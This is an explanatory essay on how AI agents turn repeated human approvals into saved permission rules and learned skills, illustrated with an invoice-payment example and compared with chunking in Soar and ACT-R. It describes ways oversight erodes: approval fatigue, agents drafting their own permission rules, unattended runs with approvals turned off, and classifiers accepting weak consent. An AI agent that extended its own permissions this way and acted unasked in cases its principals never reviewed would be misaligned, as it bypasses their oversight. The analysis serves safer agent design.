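# Risks when AI agents turn repeated approvals into standing routines

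## What does it mean for an agent to turn approvals into a routine?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person for approval first. An agent that keeps getting approval for the same kind of request can eventually stop asking. The software around it may save a rule that allows the action, or the agent may write down the whole procedure and later run it on its own. In both cases, actions that a person used to approve case by case now run without asking. This is called *compiling*, after the programming term for turning a program that people can read into one that a machine can run. Designers of cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for a general problem solver, have studied a similar step since the 1980s.

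Turning repeated approvals into a routine saves the person time and attention. But the agent will then act in cases the person never looked at, including some they would have refused.

### How a prompt interrupts an agent

A language model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, each of which names a tool and the arguments to pass to it, such as a shell command. A surrounding program reads each call, determines whether to run it, and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. The approval prompt appears after the model writes a call and before the program runs it.

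Anthropic gives an example of a permission prompt from Claude Code, its coding agent. For a request to run a project's tests, the prompt shows a short description, the exact command (`npm test`) and four possible answers. The person can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands that begin the same way, switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead, or say no. The surrounding program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Written instructions to the model therefore change which actions it attempts, but not which ones the program allows.

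People want fewer of these prompts because a prompt that nobody reads takes time and protects very little. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people approve nearly every prompt and, after enough clicking, stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue."

People who want fewer prompts may still want some, though. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all with eight or more years of experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected came up. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get past review. This is a small group of experts in one trade, so the numbers may not apply to people who use an agent for their household bills.

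When an agent compiles a routine, the person's earlier answers or the agent's own earlier work determine what happens next time. Other methods reduce approval prompts without compiling anything. A sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage, makes many prompts unnecessary. A setting can turn prompts off altogether. Claude Code's auto mode hands the decision to a second model, which makes a new judgment about each action unless an existing rule already allows it.

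### Twenty invoices

Suppose a small firm has an assistant that handles incoming bills. One supplier sends invoices regularly, and the assistant asks the bookkeeper before paying each one. She says yes twenty times. The assistant then pays the twenty-first invoice without asking.

The assistant's log shows that the bookkeeper approved twenty invoices, but not what she checked before approving them. Each time, perhaps without much thought, she had checked that the goods had arrived, the amount was about normal, and the bank details had not changed. As long as all of this is still true, she would want the assistant to pay without asking. But if the twenty-first invoice has a new account number, as in one common kind of invoice fraud, she would not approve it.

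### Permission and procedure

The assistant in the invoice example has acquired both a permission, which determines whether it needs to ask, and a procedure, which determines what it does. The procedure is to open the invoice, read off the amount and the account, fill in the payment, and send it. Permission and procedure are easy to confuse here because the assistant acquires them together, but an agent can also acquire them separately.

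Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, uses past approvals to learn when to ask permission, but it stores almost nothing about how to do the work. A small statistical model (a logistic regression) scores each proposed action using 13 features, such as the size of the change, how security-sensitive it is, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig runs the action silently, runs it and mentions it in the summary, or stops to ask the developer. Each answer adjusts the statistical model's weights. Five approvals on a utility file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, and three denials on a file that defines a programming interface make it more likely to ask about that one. The language model doesn't receive the scores and still has to work out how to do the job each time.

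Shukla and colleagues tested this on two small programming tasks with a total of eleven write operations. They gave the system, Hedwig, a history of twenty decisions, replayed three times, from an invented developer who was either cautious or permissive. Hedwig then stopped to ask six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. In this small test, the history moved the threshold for asking, but not by much, partly because the designers had Hedwig always ask about some kinds of action, however much trust had built up.

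An agent can also have a procedure without standing permission, as with an ordinary skill. A skill is a reusable procedure, written as instructions, code or both, that an agent loads when it judges it relevant. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends writing one when a person keeps pasting the same multi-step instructions into the chat. Loading the skill tells the agent what to do, but the agent still asks for permission as usual. The skill's author can add a field called `allowed-tools`, which lets the agent use the listed tools without asking. That permission lapses when the person sends their next message, although the instructions stay in the conversation.

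If the bookkeeper's assistant had only the permission, it could pay this supplier without asking, but it would work out the steps anew each month and might one day do them differently. With only the procedure, it would prepare every payment the same way and then wait for her approval. From here on, *routine* means a stored procedure together with a standing permission to carry it out without asking. A standing permission is any saved rule that lets future actions of some kind run without a prompt.

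### From one yes to an unattended run

Current products offer several levels of approval between these extremes. The narrowest applies only once. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, a plain "Yes" covers one command, and the agent asks again when it next needs the tool.

The next option on the same menu approves the tool for the rest of the running session. This approval lasts longer and also covers more, since the person was looking at one command and has now approved a tool. Duration and breadth can be set separately. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a guide to agents in the VS Code editor, lists three durations (this session, this workspace, always) and advises people who want tighter control to allow only the exact command in the current session.

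A saved rule extends an approval beyond the current session. If a person chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for `npm test`, Claude Code writes a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. The saved pattern is `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, so it also covers arguments that nobody has seen yet. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. An approval to change files lasts only until the session ends.

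OpenAI's *Rules* documents a similar mechanism in Codex, the company's coding agent. When a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex writes a rule to a file in the user's home directory so that future runs can skip the prompt. By default, Codex may also propose the rule, as a prefix that matching commands must begin with. The agent asking for permission can therefore also draft the permission, and OpenAI advises people to review the suggested prefix carefully. Anthropic reports that many users save blanket rules for convenience, including unrestricted access to the shell.

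The discussion so far concerns permission, but a routine also includes a procedure, which an agent can save as a learned skill. The clearest example is Hermes Agent, a general assistant that people can use from a terminal or a messaging app. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent writes a skill when it has worked out a multi-step workflow worth repeating, when it has hit errors and then found a path that works, or when the user has corrected it. A user can also dictate one. The documentation gives the example of filing an expense (open the portal, start a new expense, attach the receipt, submit), which is similar to paying an invoice. By default, Hermes writes skills without approval, sometimes in a background review after the conversation has moved on, but users can turn on a setting that makes every such change wait for a person's approval.

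Claude Code has a narrower version. When someone runs its `/verify` command in a project that has no recorded recipe for building and launching the app, the agent works one out and saves it to a file. If that file is at the root of the repository, later sessions are instructed to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests.

In the last step, the agent can start work without anyone present. Anthropic offers cloud scheduled tasks, which it used to call "routines", a narrower use of the word than the one above. Each task combines a saved prompt with code repositories and connectors, which link to outside services such as Slack. A schedule, a call from another program or a GitHub event can start it. The agent can write to any connected service the task includes, and by default the task includes all of them. Its actions there appear under the user's name.

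Anthropic treats a scheduled task's saved prompt as the agent's assignment, not as the person's approval of particular actions during the run. The auto-mode classifier normally decides whether to approve those actions, though some still halt the run until a person answers. By contrast, OpenAI's *Automations* explains that scheduled runs in Codex use an approval policy of "never" wherever the organisation allows it. One of its example automations reviews the past day's sessions to create new skills, so an unattended job can write procedures for later use. Scheduled jobs can also use skills. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes recurring jobs in Hermes that have skills attached and start each run in a fresh session.

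These steps don't have to happen in order. Hermes can write a skill without any approvals, and a person can set up a scheduled task on the first day. Hedwig is closest to the invoice story because it learns directly from repeated approvals, but it compiles only the part of the process where the agent asks for approval.

### The parts of a skill

A more exact definition makes it easier to find where a routine can go wrong. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey of work on agent skills, defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R).

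- **C** is the applicability condition, a function O × G → {0, 1}. It takes what the agent currently observes (O) and its goal (G), and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation.
- **π** is the policy, a function O × H → A ∪ Σ. From the current observation and the history so far (H), it picks the next move, which is either a basic action from the set A or another skill from the library Σ.
- **T** is the termination condition, O × H × G → {0, 1}. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, successfully or not.
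- **R** is the interface: a name, the parameters to supply and what comes back. The agent or another program uses it to call the skill.

Jiang and colleagues justify each part of the definition by showing what fails without it. Without C, the skill cannot select itself. Without T, a caller has no signal for when to resume, so skills cannot be combined. Without R, no program can call the skill, and without π, the skill is only a label with nothing to run. The definition also distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories of past events. A tool is a single operation with no decisions inside it, a plan serves one occasion, and a memory records what happened rather than how to act.

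In the invoice case, C might be "a new invoice from this supplier has arrived". π reads the invoice and sends the payment, T is met when the bank confirms the payment, and R is a command such as `pay_invoice` with the invoice as its parameter.

None of the four letters stands for permission. Jiang and colleagues treat permission controls as part of the environment in which a skill runs, which fits the separation drawn above. One can write the permission as a further function P: A → {0, 1}, which takes a proposed action and returns 1 if it may run without a prompt. A routine is then the pair (S, P). In Claude Code and Codex, a saved rule for shell commands matches the command itself, so P depends on the action and very little on the circumstances. C checks the circumstances before anything starts.

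In practice C is often loose. In Claude Code it is mainly a written description of what the skill does and when to use it, and the model decides from that description whether the skill applies. Jiang and colleagues note that implementations often compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold, so the yes-or-no answer in the definition is a simplification.

A misfire begins when C returns 1 for a case that it should have excluded. π then carries out the right steps in the wrong situation, P lets the payment through because it resembles the earlier ones, and T reports success. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes the same hazard, in which an agent learns a skill from one success and later reuses it where it no longer fits.

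When Anthropic's engineers examined dangerous actions that their classifier had wrongly let through, they found that it had accepted weak signs of consent, such as an earlier yes to something similar. They commented that "one approval isn't a pattern". The bookkeeper's twenty approvals do form a pattern, but they fit at least two rules. One is "pay this supplier's invoices", and another is "pay this supplier's invoices when the goods are here, the amount is usual and the account is the same". A careful author could write the checks on amount and account into C, since the invoice shows the amount and the account number and the assistant can compare them with earlier ones. But if the bookkeeper knew the goods were there because she had walked past the stockroom, their arrival was never in O, and no condition defined over O can test for it.

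## How does a cognitive architecture turn solved problems into automatic rules?

The bookkeeper's assistant has a record of her answers but not of her reasons. Soar, a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s, can learn from a record of its own reasoning. When it solves a problem, it keeps a trace of the steps and uses it to find which facts the answer depended on. It then stores a rule that leads directly from those facts to the answer. ACT-R, another architecture, also turns slow reasoning into rules, but a new rule takes over only after the same reasoning has recurred many times. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes these as the two oldest and most widely used architectures. Researchers use Soar mainly to build AI agents and ACT-R mainly to model human thought.

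### What Soar does when it gets stuck

A Soar agent's skills are if-then rules. The if-part describes a pattern in working memory, the short-term store that holds the agent's goals, its perceptions and whatever it has worked out so far. The then-part adds to that memory or changes it.

In each decision cycle, new perceptions enter working memory, and all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some rules add detail about the situation. Others propose operators, which are possible actions such as moving a block or recalling a fact, and still others add preferences among the proposals. When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules carry it out, and the cycle starts again.

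A Soar agent reaches an impasse when its preferences don't determine which operator to select. For example, a robot trying to reach a particular room might be able to leave by either of two doors but have no rule that ranks them. An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out.

Soar responds by opening a subgoal, a separate workspace where the same cycle runs to resolve the impasse. There the robot can simulate going through each door and compare where it would end up. If the left door turns out better, a rule adds that preference to the original problem. This preference, the *result* of the subgoal, resolves the impasse, and Soar discards everything else in the workspace.

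Chunking happens as soon as the result appears. Soar builds a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions are the facts in the original problem that the result depended on, and its action is the result. The next time those facts hold, the chunk fires during the ordinary cycle and the robot prefers the left door at once. The robot learns this from a single episode, without a teacher.

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, took the word "chunk" from the psychology of memory, where it means a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. Psychologists had used the idea to explain why chess masters reproduce positions from memory better than novices. Laird and his co-authors wanted to know whether one simple mechanism could be the basis for learning in general, without a separate problem solver to decide what to learn.

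The savings in reasoning can be large. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured eight tasks, most of them small puzzles, in which Soar learned 3 to 14 chunks. The chunks reduced the number of rule actions needed by a factor of 5 to 14, but in four of the tasks the extra time spent testing rules cancelled the gain.

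### Tracing a result back to its conditions

To build a chunk, Soar has to find out which facts mattered. It does this by *backtracing*, which means following the record of rule firings backwards from the result. Tambe and colleagues explain it with a simplified example. Six objects, A to F, are in working memory before the subgoal opens. Inside the subgoal, four rules fire:

- P1 examines A and B and produces G.
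- P2 and P3 between them examine C, D, E and F, and produce H and I.
- P4 examines H and I and produces J, which is the result.

Backtracing starts from J. P4 produced it from H and I, which exist only inside the subgoal, so Soar goes back another step to P2 and P3. Those rules examined C, D, E and F, which were there before the subgoal opened, so the search stops. The new rule is:

C & D & E & F → J

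The chunk omits H and I because the agent creates them only during the reasoning that the chunk is meant to replace. It omits A and B because they had no effect on the result. The agent derived G from them, but no step that led to J used G.

Suppose a Soar agent handled the supplier's invoices and decided for itself whether to pay. It compares the account number with the one on file, compares the amount with earlier amounts, and looks for a delivery note. It also works out the weekday of the invoice date but doesn't use it. After a single payment, backtracing would produce a chunk that includes all three checks but not the weekday. An invoice with a new account number wouldn't match the chunk, so the agent would have to reason about it from scratch.

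### Which values become variables

A chunk that named the exact objects in the original problem would almost never fire again, so Soar replaces some of the values with variables. Which values it replaces determines how broadly the rule applies.

Older versions of Soar generalized cautiously, turning only its internal names for objects into variables and keeping every other value as it was. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the part of the Soar manual that covers chunking, shows the effect on an agent that does subtraction. One of its old chunks gives the answer 3 when the agent takes 7 from 0, the next column to the left has a 0 on top, and the column after that has a 5. If the 5 were a 6, the agent would need another chunk. Under version 9.4, this agent learned 1,263 such rules.

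Under version 9.6, the same agent learns 8 chunks. The one corresponding to the chunk above applies to any column where the top digit is smaller than the bottom one and the agent has to borrow past a zero. It looks up the answer in the agent's table of subtraction facts.

The newer method, explanation-based behavior summarization, does this by recording both the values that matched and the rules behind them, including the rules' variables and any limits on what those variables can be. The old trace listed only the values. Soar then groups the variables into *identities*, each of which is the set of all variables in the trace that refer to the same underlying object.

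Variables share an identity when rules connect them. A variable that appears twice in one rule has one identity throughout that rule. If one rule creates an element and another rule tests it, the variables in corresponding positions also share an identity. Without such a connection, Soar keeps two variables separate even if both matched the same value, such as the number 3, so they can take different values in the chunk.

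If a rule in the chain tests for a particular constant, the chunk must keep that constant. Soar also carries over limits such as "less than 7". However, a Soar rule can't state a condition on a sum. If one rule adds two numbers and the next requires the total to be below 5, the chunk keeps the two original numbers as constants. This makes the chunk narrower than it needs to be, but it won't fire when the total is too high.

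In the invoice example, how broadly the chunk applied would therefore depend on the agent's own rules. If they compared the account on the invoice with the account on file, both would become the same variable, and the chunk could apply to any supplier whose two account numbers matched. If one of the rules named this supplier, the chunk would apply only to this supplier.

### When is a learned rule correct?

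Chunking aims for the most general rule that is still correct. Soar's manual defines a rule's generality as the range of similar situations in which it can apply, and it calls a rule correct if it produces exactly the results that the original problem solving would have produced. A rule is over-general if it can apply in situations where the original problem solving would never have occurred.

The manual describes a test for whether a chunk is correct. If the chunk is kept from firing and the same situation comes up again, the agent should reach an impasse, repeat its earlier reasoning, and arrive at the result the chunk would have given.

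Let f(s) be the result of the original reasoning in situation s, undefined where that reasoning would not take place, and let c(s) be the result the chunk produces. The chunk is correct if c(s) = f(s) in every situation where it fires. It is over-general if it fires in some situation where f(s) is undefined. Every over-general chunk is therefore incorrect, but a chunk can also be incorrect because it fires where f(s) is defined and gives a different result.

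Under this standard, a rule is correct if it matches the agent's own reasoning, even if that reasoning was poor. An agent that never thought to check account numbers would learn a chunk that pays the fraudster, and the chunk would count as correct.

Laird describes the new method as ensuring correct rules. But according to the manual, over-general or otherwise incorrect rules can still arise in several ways, and Soar doesn't yet have filters for all of them.

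Soar discards a chunk if backtracing shows that the agent picked an operator at random or on the basis of numerical preferences. The same situation might lead to a different choice next time, so no fixed rule could be sure to reproduce it. Laird plans to relax this restriction so that Soar would add the chunk once enough experience had accumulated to make it very probably correct. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so by Soar's current standard, much of their reasoning would be unfit to compile into rules.

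### Why a new rule in ACT-R has to wait

ACT-R, the architecture developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, keeps facts in one long-term memory and rules in another. Someone who has just read the instructions for a task stores them as facts. General-purpose rules fetch the instructions one at a time and carry them out. This is slow because memory returns only one fact at a time.

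ACT-R speeds this up through *production compilation*, which merges two if-then rules ("productions") that fire one after the other. If the first rule requests a fact from memory and the second uses it, the merged rule has the fact built in.

*The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, Huss and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of airline pilots entering their route into a computer. One general rule looks up an instruction for the current task in memory, and another presses the key the instruction names if its precondition holds. Here, the instruction is to press the LEGS key when the display is not on the page that lists the route. Compilation produces a rule that presses LEGS whenever the pilot is doing this task and that page is not showing, without looking up the instruction.

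Merging rules in this way makes them more specific. In *Production Compilation*, Taatgen and Lee (2003) start with three rules for adding any three numbers. After practice on 1, 2 and 3, ACT-R has a rule that gives 6 only for those numbers. Soar or ACT-R's predecessor could have learned to add any three numbers in one step, which people generally can't do even with long experience. The predecessor also generalised rules by dropping conditions. Anderson later abandoned its learning mechanism, partly for lack of evidence and partly because it had too many chances to learn faulty rules, some of which caused endless loops.

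The new rule doesn't take over immediately. ACT-R gives every rule a number called its utility, and when several rules match, it usually picks the one with the highest. A newly compiled rule starts at zero and loses to the older rule it came from. Each time the same two rules fire in sequence again, ACT-R re-creates the merged rule and moves its utility closer to the older rule's. As a formula:

U_new ← U_new + α(U_old − U_new)

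Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The choice between rules is noisy, so a slightly weaker rule sometimes wins. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, give the probability of picking rule i as

P(i) = e^(U_i/t) / Σ_j e^(U_j/t)

where the sum runs over all the rules that match, and t sets the amount of noise. They use a value of about 0.5. For illustration, take an older rule with a utility of 5 and a learning rate of 0.2:

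| Times re-created | Utility of the new rule | Chance of being picked over the older rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 3.36 | 4% |
| 10 | 4.46 | 25% |
| 20 | 4.94 | 47% |

Repetition alone can only raise the new rule's utility to that of the old one. Once ACT-R starts picking the new rule, the rule also receives rewards, and the same formula updates its utility with the reward in place of U_old. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, gives 0.2 as the default learning rate and explains that a rule gets less reward the longer ago it fired. A compiled rule skips a memory lookup, so its reward comes sooner and is larger, and its utility can eventually exceed the old rule's.

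This gradual change fits how people learn. Taatgen and Lee built a model of a simplified air traffic control task and compared it with data from 65 students. Over ten trials, the number of planes the model landed followed the students' improvement closely (r² = 0.97), with all of ACT-R's settings at their defaults. The model did better than them at first, probably because it began with a complete set of instructions, while the students had to learn some things as they went.

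### Twenty answers without reasons

Chunking is a kind of explanation-based learning, in which the learner can generalize from one example because it can explain why the answer followed. A run of approvals provides many answers without explaining them, so learning from it is closer to induction, or guessing a general rule from examples.

Suppose ten features were the same on all twenty invoices, including the account number, the currency, the delivery note and the page layout. Any of the ten might have been a condition of the bookkeeper's approval, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of conditions, all equally consistent with the record. Approving another invoice with the same ten features would eliminate none of them. An approved invoice with a different layout would show that the layout didn't matter. A refusal would also help narrow the possibilities, especially if only one feature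 had changed. Soar avoids this guesswork because its trace records which features the reasoning used.

ACT-R's waiting period looks like an answer to the problem, since it also demands repetition before a rule takes over. But repetition raises the rule's utility and leaves its conditions unchanged. An earlier version of ACT-R makes this easy to see. As Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson describe it, a rule's utility is PG − C, where G is the value of the goal, C is the expected cost, and P is the estimated chance of success:

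P = successes / (successes + failures)

Both counts start above zero so one early success doesn't push P straight to 1. If they start at 5 each and every approval counts as a success, twenty approvals raise P from 0.5 to 25/30, or about 0.83. The assistant is now much more confident in the rule "pay this supplier's invoices", which still doesn't mention the account number.

Taatgen and Lee describe a very similar case. In their air traffic task, a learner remembers successfully landing a DC-10 on the short runway. Following two general rules, the learner looks for a similar past success and repeats it. Compilation merges these rules with the memory into a new rule to land every DC-10 on the short runway, even though this is allowed only in some weather and runway conditions. Taatgen and Lee blame the strategy of copying past successes rather than compilation, which seems right, since the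 compiled rule does what the slower reasoning would have done. But an assistant that learns from approvals follows the same strategy, and compilation removes the pause in which it might have checked whether current conditions allow the action.

A language model's training data includes text about invoice fraud, so the model could predict that a bookkeeper cares about account numbers and not about page layout. This should help a good deal with common risks. But because the prediction would come from general knowledge and not from her, it would miss anything peculiar to her firm, such as a supplier whose deliveries often arrive incomplete.

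The agent could also ask for the conditions directly, and an experiment with people suggests that stating them helps. Taatgen, Huss and colleagues taught 31 students to change routes on a simulated version of the pilots' computer. About half got a numbered list of steps adapted from an airline's training programme. The rest got instructions that also explained when each step applies and what it should achieve. The two groups did about equally well on easy problems, where the procedure worked as written (90% and 94% correct). On hard problems, which the procedure didn't quite fit, the list group got 70% right and the other group got 90%.

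In a second experiment, with 40 students, some tasks were already half finished or contained an error. The group that knew the conditions again did better overall, 89% to 79%, though the difference on tasks with an error fell just short of statistical significance. The result may not apply to language models, since these were students following instructions. It is still relevant to how to write a skill, because a bare list of steps can look adequate until an unusual case comes up.

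### Knowledge compilation in language-model agents

Soar and ACT-R both use *knowledge compilation*, which means storing the results of computationally demanding reasoning in a compact form for direct use later. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, looked for this and other recurring designs in agents built on language models. They concluded that knowledge compilation suited such agents well but was not yet mainstream.

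The case for storing an agent's conclusions is that it would save computation. ReAct, an influential method in which an agent writes out its thoughts before acting, at least doubles the number of calls to the model. Models trained to reason at length need still more computation for each answer. An agent that could store its conclusions would need to do the reasoning only once, provided that similar problems came up again and that finding the right stored item continued to take little computation.

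Wray and colleagues found several partial examples. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, turns its solutions into programs it can run again. Reflexion writes comments on its failed attempts and reads them before it retries, which helps with the same task but hardly at all with others. ExpeL, the closest example, works through practice problems and draws general lessons from them in plain English, but only in a separate training stage, whereas Soar and ACT-R learn while they work.

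The paper compares designs and reports no experiment. Laird is one of Soar's creators, so he could be expected to consider its mechanisms relevant. None of the systems the paper discusses under knowledge compilation uses a person's approvals to learn when it may act without asking.

Hermes Agent has since narrowed part of the gap by writing skills during or just after ordinary work, without the separate training stage that ExpeL needs. But it writes a skill by having a language model describe what worked, with no step like backtracing. The model may have written out its reasoning, but no record links each sentence to the inputs that the outcome depended on. If the agent compared two account numbers while working out how to pay an invoice, Soar's method would put that comparison into the rule automatically, while a Hermes skill would include it only if the model mentioned it.

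## When does a learned rule fire in the wrong situation?

Soar builds new rules from traces of its own reasoning, a process called chunking, so a rule can include a condition only if that condition appears in the trace. Soar's manual describes several kinds of reasoning that chunking can't summarise correctly. In these cases, the agent solves the current problem correctly but learns a rule that leaves out part of what it did. Agents built on language models can lose the same kinds of information when they write a skill or save a permission.

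### What the trace leaves out

Suppose the invoice agent opens a subgoal to decide whether to pay, and checks for warning signs there. One rule adds a warning if the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file. Another rule pays if there is no warning. On an ordinary invoice the first rule never fires, so the trace contains nothing about account numbers. The payment depended on the absence of a warning, but Soar has no general way to work out why something is absent from a subgoal, so it ignores that test when it builds the chunk. The resulting chunk will pay an invoice with a new account number, because it fires before the agent has checked for warnings.

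The manual advises designers to restructure the task. If the agent looks for warnings before it considers payment, and attaches them to the invoice, the chunk can include "no warning on this invoice" as an ordinary condition. It would also help to test that the two numbers match, rather than that no mismatch was found, because only a match leaves a trace. Alternatively, a designer can have Soar reject every chunk that relied on this kind of absence. Soar accepts such chunks by default because many are harmless and because the filter would stop all learning in some agents.

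Soar can also lose the reasons for choosing one action over another. By default, backtracing skips the rules that ranked an operator above the alternatives. In some agents, these rankings affect whether the answer is right, although the traditional view was that they only help an agent find it sooner. Suppose both "pay" and "hold for review" are possible for any invoice, and a rule prefers "pay" when the amount is close to earlier amounts. The choice depends on the amount, but the chunk won't include that condition, so it will pay a bill for ten times the usual sum. A setting called `add-osk` makes backtracing follow the rankings as well and adds their conditions to the chunk. It is off by default because it takes extra computation and not all agents need it.

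Some conclusions depend on having run out of alternatives. To check for duplicates, the agent might compare a new invoice with every invoice it has already paid and, when none are left, mark the new one as "not a duplicate". In Soar, running out of things to do causes a further impasse, and the rule that adds the mark may test only for that impasse. Backtracing then finds no conditions, and Soar rejects the chunk. But the mark stays in memory, and a later chunk that relies on it will leave out the whole search, so the agent could pay the same invoice twice. To prevent this, the designer has to add a special test by hand, which the manual calls "a bit of a hack". The test stops Soar from building a chunk from this result or from anything that depends on it. The agent then has to search again for every invoice, as a duplicate check should.

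Soar does not build chunks from random choices, which prevents a similar loss. Suppose the agent phones one supplier in ten, chosen at random, to confirm the account before it pays. A chunk learned from one of the other payments would make the agent pay without phoning every time, ending the spot checks even though it had followed its procedure exactly.

Recalled facts cause a different problem. Suppose that, inside the subgoal, the agent recalls from long-term memory that a supplier is on the firm's approved list. Soar treats the fact as part of the subgoal's own work and leaves it out of the chunk, so the agent will then pay suppliers whether or not they are on the list. The agent can avoid this by looking the fact up before the subgoal opens. Even then, the firm may change its list after the agent has learned the rule. Soar also can't trace why its memory returned one fact and not another.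 The fact may have been the most active memory at that moment, and next time the agent might recall something else and reach a different answer.

A learned rule can also be incorrect without being over-general, for example by firing in the right situation but too many times. Suppose the goods came in three part-deliveries, and a rule adds a "goods arrived" note to working memory for each delivery slip. Working memory keeps only one copy of the note, so the agent pays once. The chunk learned from this refers to the slips directly, so it matches three times and can produce three payments. The designer can prevent this by having the agent put the shared note in the original problem, outside the subgoal.

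Soar 9.6.0 has only one optional filter against such errors, and it covers only absences. Soar also counts how many chunks relied on an absence or on recalled knowledge, so designers can at least see where to look. Skills that language models write come with no such count.

### Rules that still need the instruction

The omissions so far are unwanted. An agent that learns from instruction, however, has to leave something out on purpose.

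Suppose the bookkeeper tells a Soar agent, "Pay this supplier's invoices if the goods are here." The agent reads the instruction, checks for the goods and pays. The payment depended on the instruction, so backtracing includes it in the chunk:

invoice & goods here & instruction → pay

According to the manual, such a rule would be useless. The agent would still need the instruction every time it did the task, so the rule would save no one any work.

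There is a way around this, which exploits the way Soar treats recalled facts. The agent first stores the instruction in long-term memory and later recalls it inside the subgoal where the learning takes place. Soar then leaves the instruction out of the chunk, just as it left out the approved list. But the chunk also loses any test that the agent made only by consulting the instruction. If the agent read "if the goods are here" without connecting those words to anything in its surroundings, the result could be:

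invoice → pay

To prevent this, every rule that uses the recalled instruction must also test the corresponding facts in the original problem. A rule that reads "goods" in the instruction also has to find the goods, or a delivery slip for them, in the current situation. The agent then learns:

invoice & goods here → pay

This chunk runs without the instruction and still checks what the instruction asked for. But the method depends on the instruction stating its conditions. If the bookkeeper had said only "pay this one", she would have given the agent no conditions to check.

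### How Instructo-Soar looks for reasons

People often leave out the conditions when they tell someone what to do. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) gives the example of an agent that has to hold open an office door. When it asks how, the instructor tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. If the agent simply memorised this, it would fetch a red block whenever it had to hold a door open. But the object can be any colour and doesn't have to be a block, as long as it is heavy enough, say over five pounds, for friction with the floor to hold the door. The correct rule therefore depends on weight, which the instructor never mentioned.

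Huffman and Laird built an agent, Instructo-Soar, that tries to find such conditions for itself. It controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, buttons and blocks, and takes instructions in English. For each instruction, the agent determines the situation S it applies to and the goal G it should serve. It then simulates taking the instructed step from S and continuing with whatever else it knows how to do. If the simulation reaches G, it serves as the agent's explanation of the instruction, and chunking keeps only the features of S and of the instruction that the success depended on.

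When the agent first learns a new task, such as picking up a red block, it can't explain the steps because it doesn't yet know what "pick up" is meant to achieve or which steps remain. So it memorises the steps word for word, and at this stage it can repeat only that exact task. When the instructor says the task is finished, the agent guesses that the goal is everything that has changed since the start. It shows this guess to the instructor, who might reply that the robot doesn't need to end up at the yellow table.

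The agent waits until then to go back and simulate each step. From "Move to the yellow table" it learns to move to whichever table the object is on, as long as the object is small and the gripper is open. This rule leaves out the table's colour, but it includes the object's size because the agent knows that its gripper can grasp only small things.

When the agent knows too little to complete the explanation, it can wait until it has learned more, guess the missing fact, ask the instructor, or give up on explaining and guess the rule's conditions directly. It chooses based on the point the conversation has reached, and asks by default. In one sample dialogue, the instructor says never to grasp red blocks, the agent asks why, and the instructor answers that they are explosive.

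Huffman and Laird also removed the agent's knowledge of side effects, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The simulation of "pick up" then failed, leaving the agent without an explanation, so it fell back on rules of thumb. One was to keep any relationship that linked an object in the instruction to an object in the goal, such as the block being on the table. The rule it guessed was too narrow because it applied only to blocks, although the robot can pick up other small objects, and too broad because it included blocks too large to grasp. The agent asks the instructor to check a guessed rule before adopting it, so a person could have corrected both mistakes.

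Instructo-Soar was demonstrated in a tiny world that it perceived perfectly, and it has no way to deal with wrong beliefs. If it simulates many steps in a row, small errors can add up, and occasionally a simulation succeeds where the real sequence would fail.

For the invoice agent, the guess about the goal would be an even bigger problem. Huffman and Laird note that a task can depend on features that it doesn't change, such as the colours of the blocks used to build a stoplight. When the bookkeeper approves an invoice, money leaves the firm's account and the invoice counts as paid. If the agent took these changes as the goal, it could simulate a payment to any account number and the simulation would succeed, so the account check would never enter the rule. The check belongs there only if the goal is something like "the right supplier has its money for goods that arrived", and the bookkeeper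 would have to tell the agent that.

### When the yes drops out

An approval is a very short instruction with no conditions attached. If a Soar agent asked the bookkeeper before paying, her answer would be one of the facts that the payment depended on, and the chunk would include it:

invoice & yes → pay

As long as the yes remains a condition, the agent has to ask about every invoice. It may prepare the payment faster than before, but it never runs alone. If the yes drops out and nothing replaces it, the agent pays whatever this supplier sends. To run alone without doing that, the routine has to test for the things the bookkeeper was checking:

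invoice & goods here & usual amount & same account → pay

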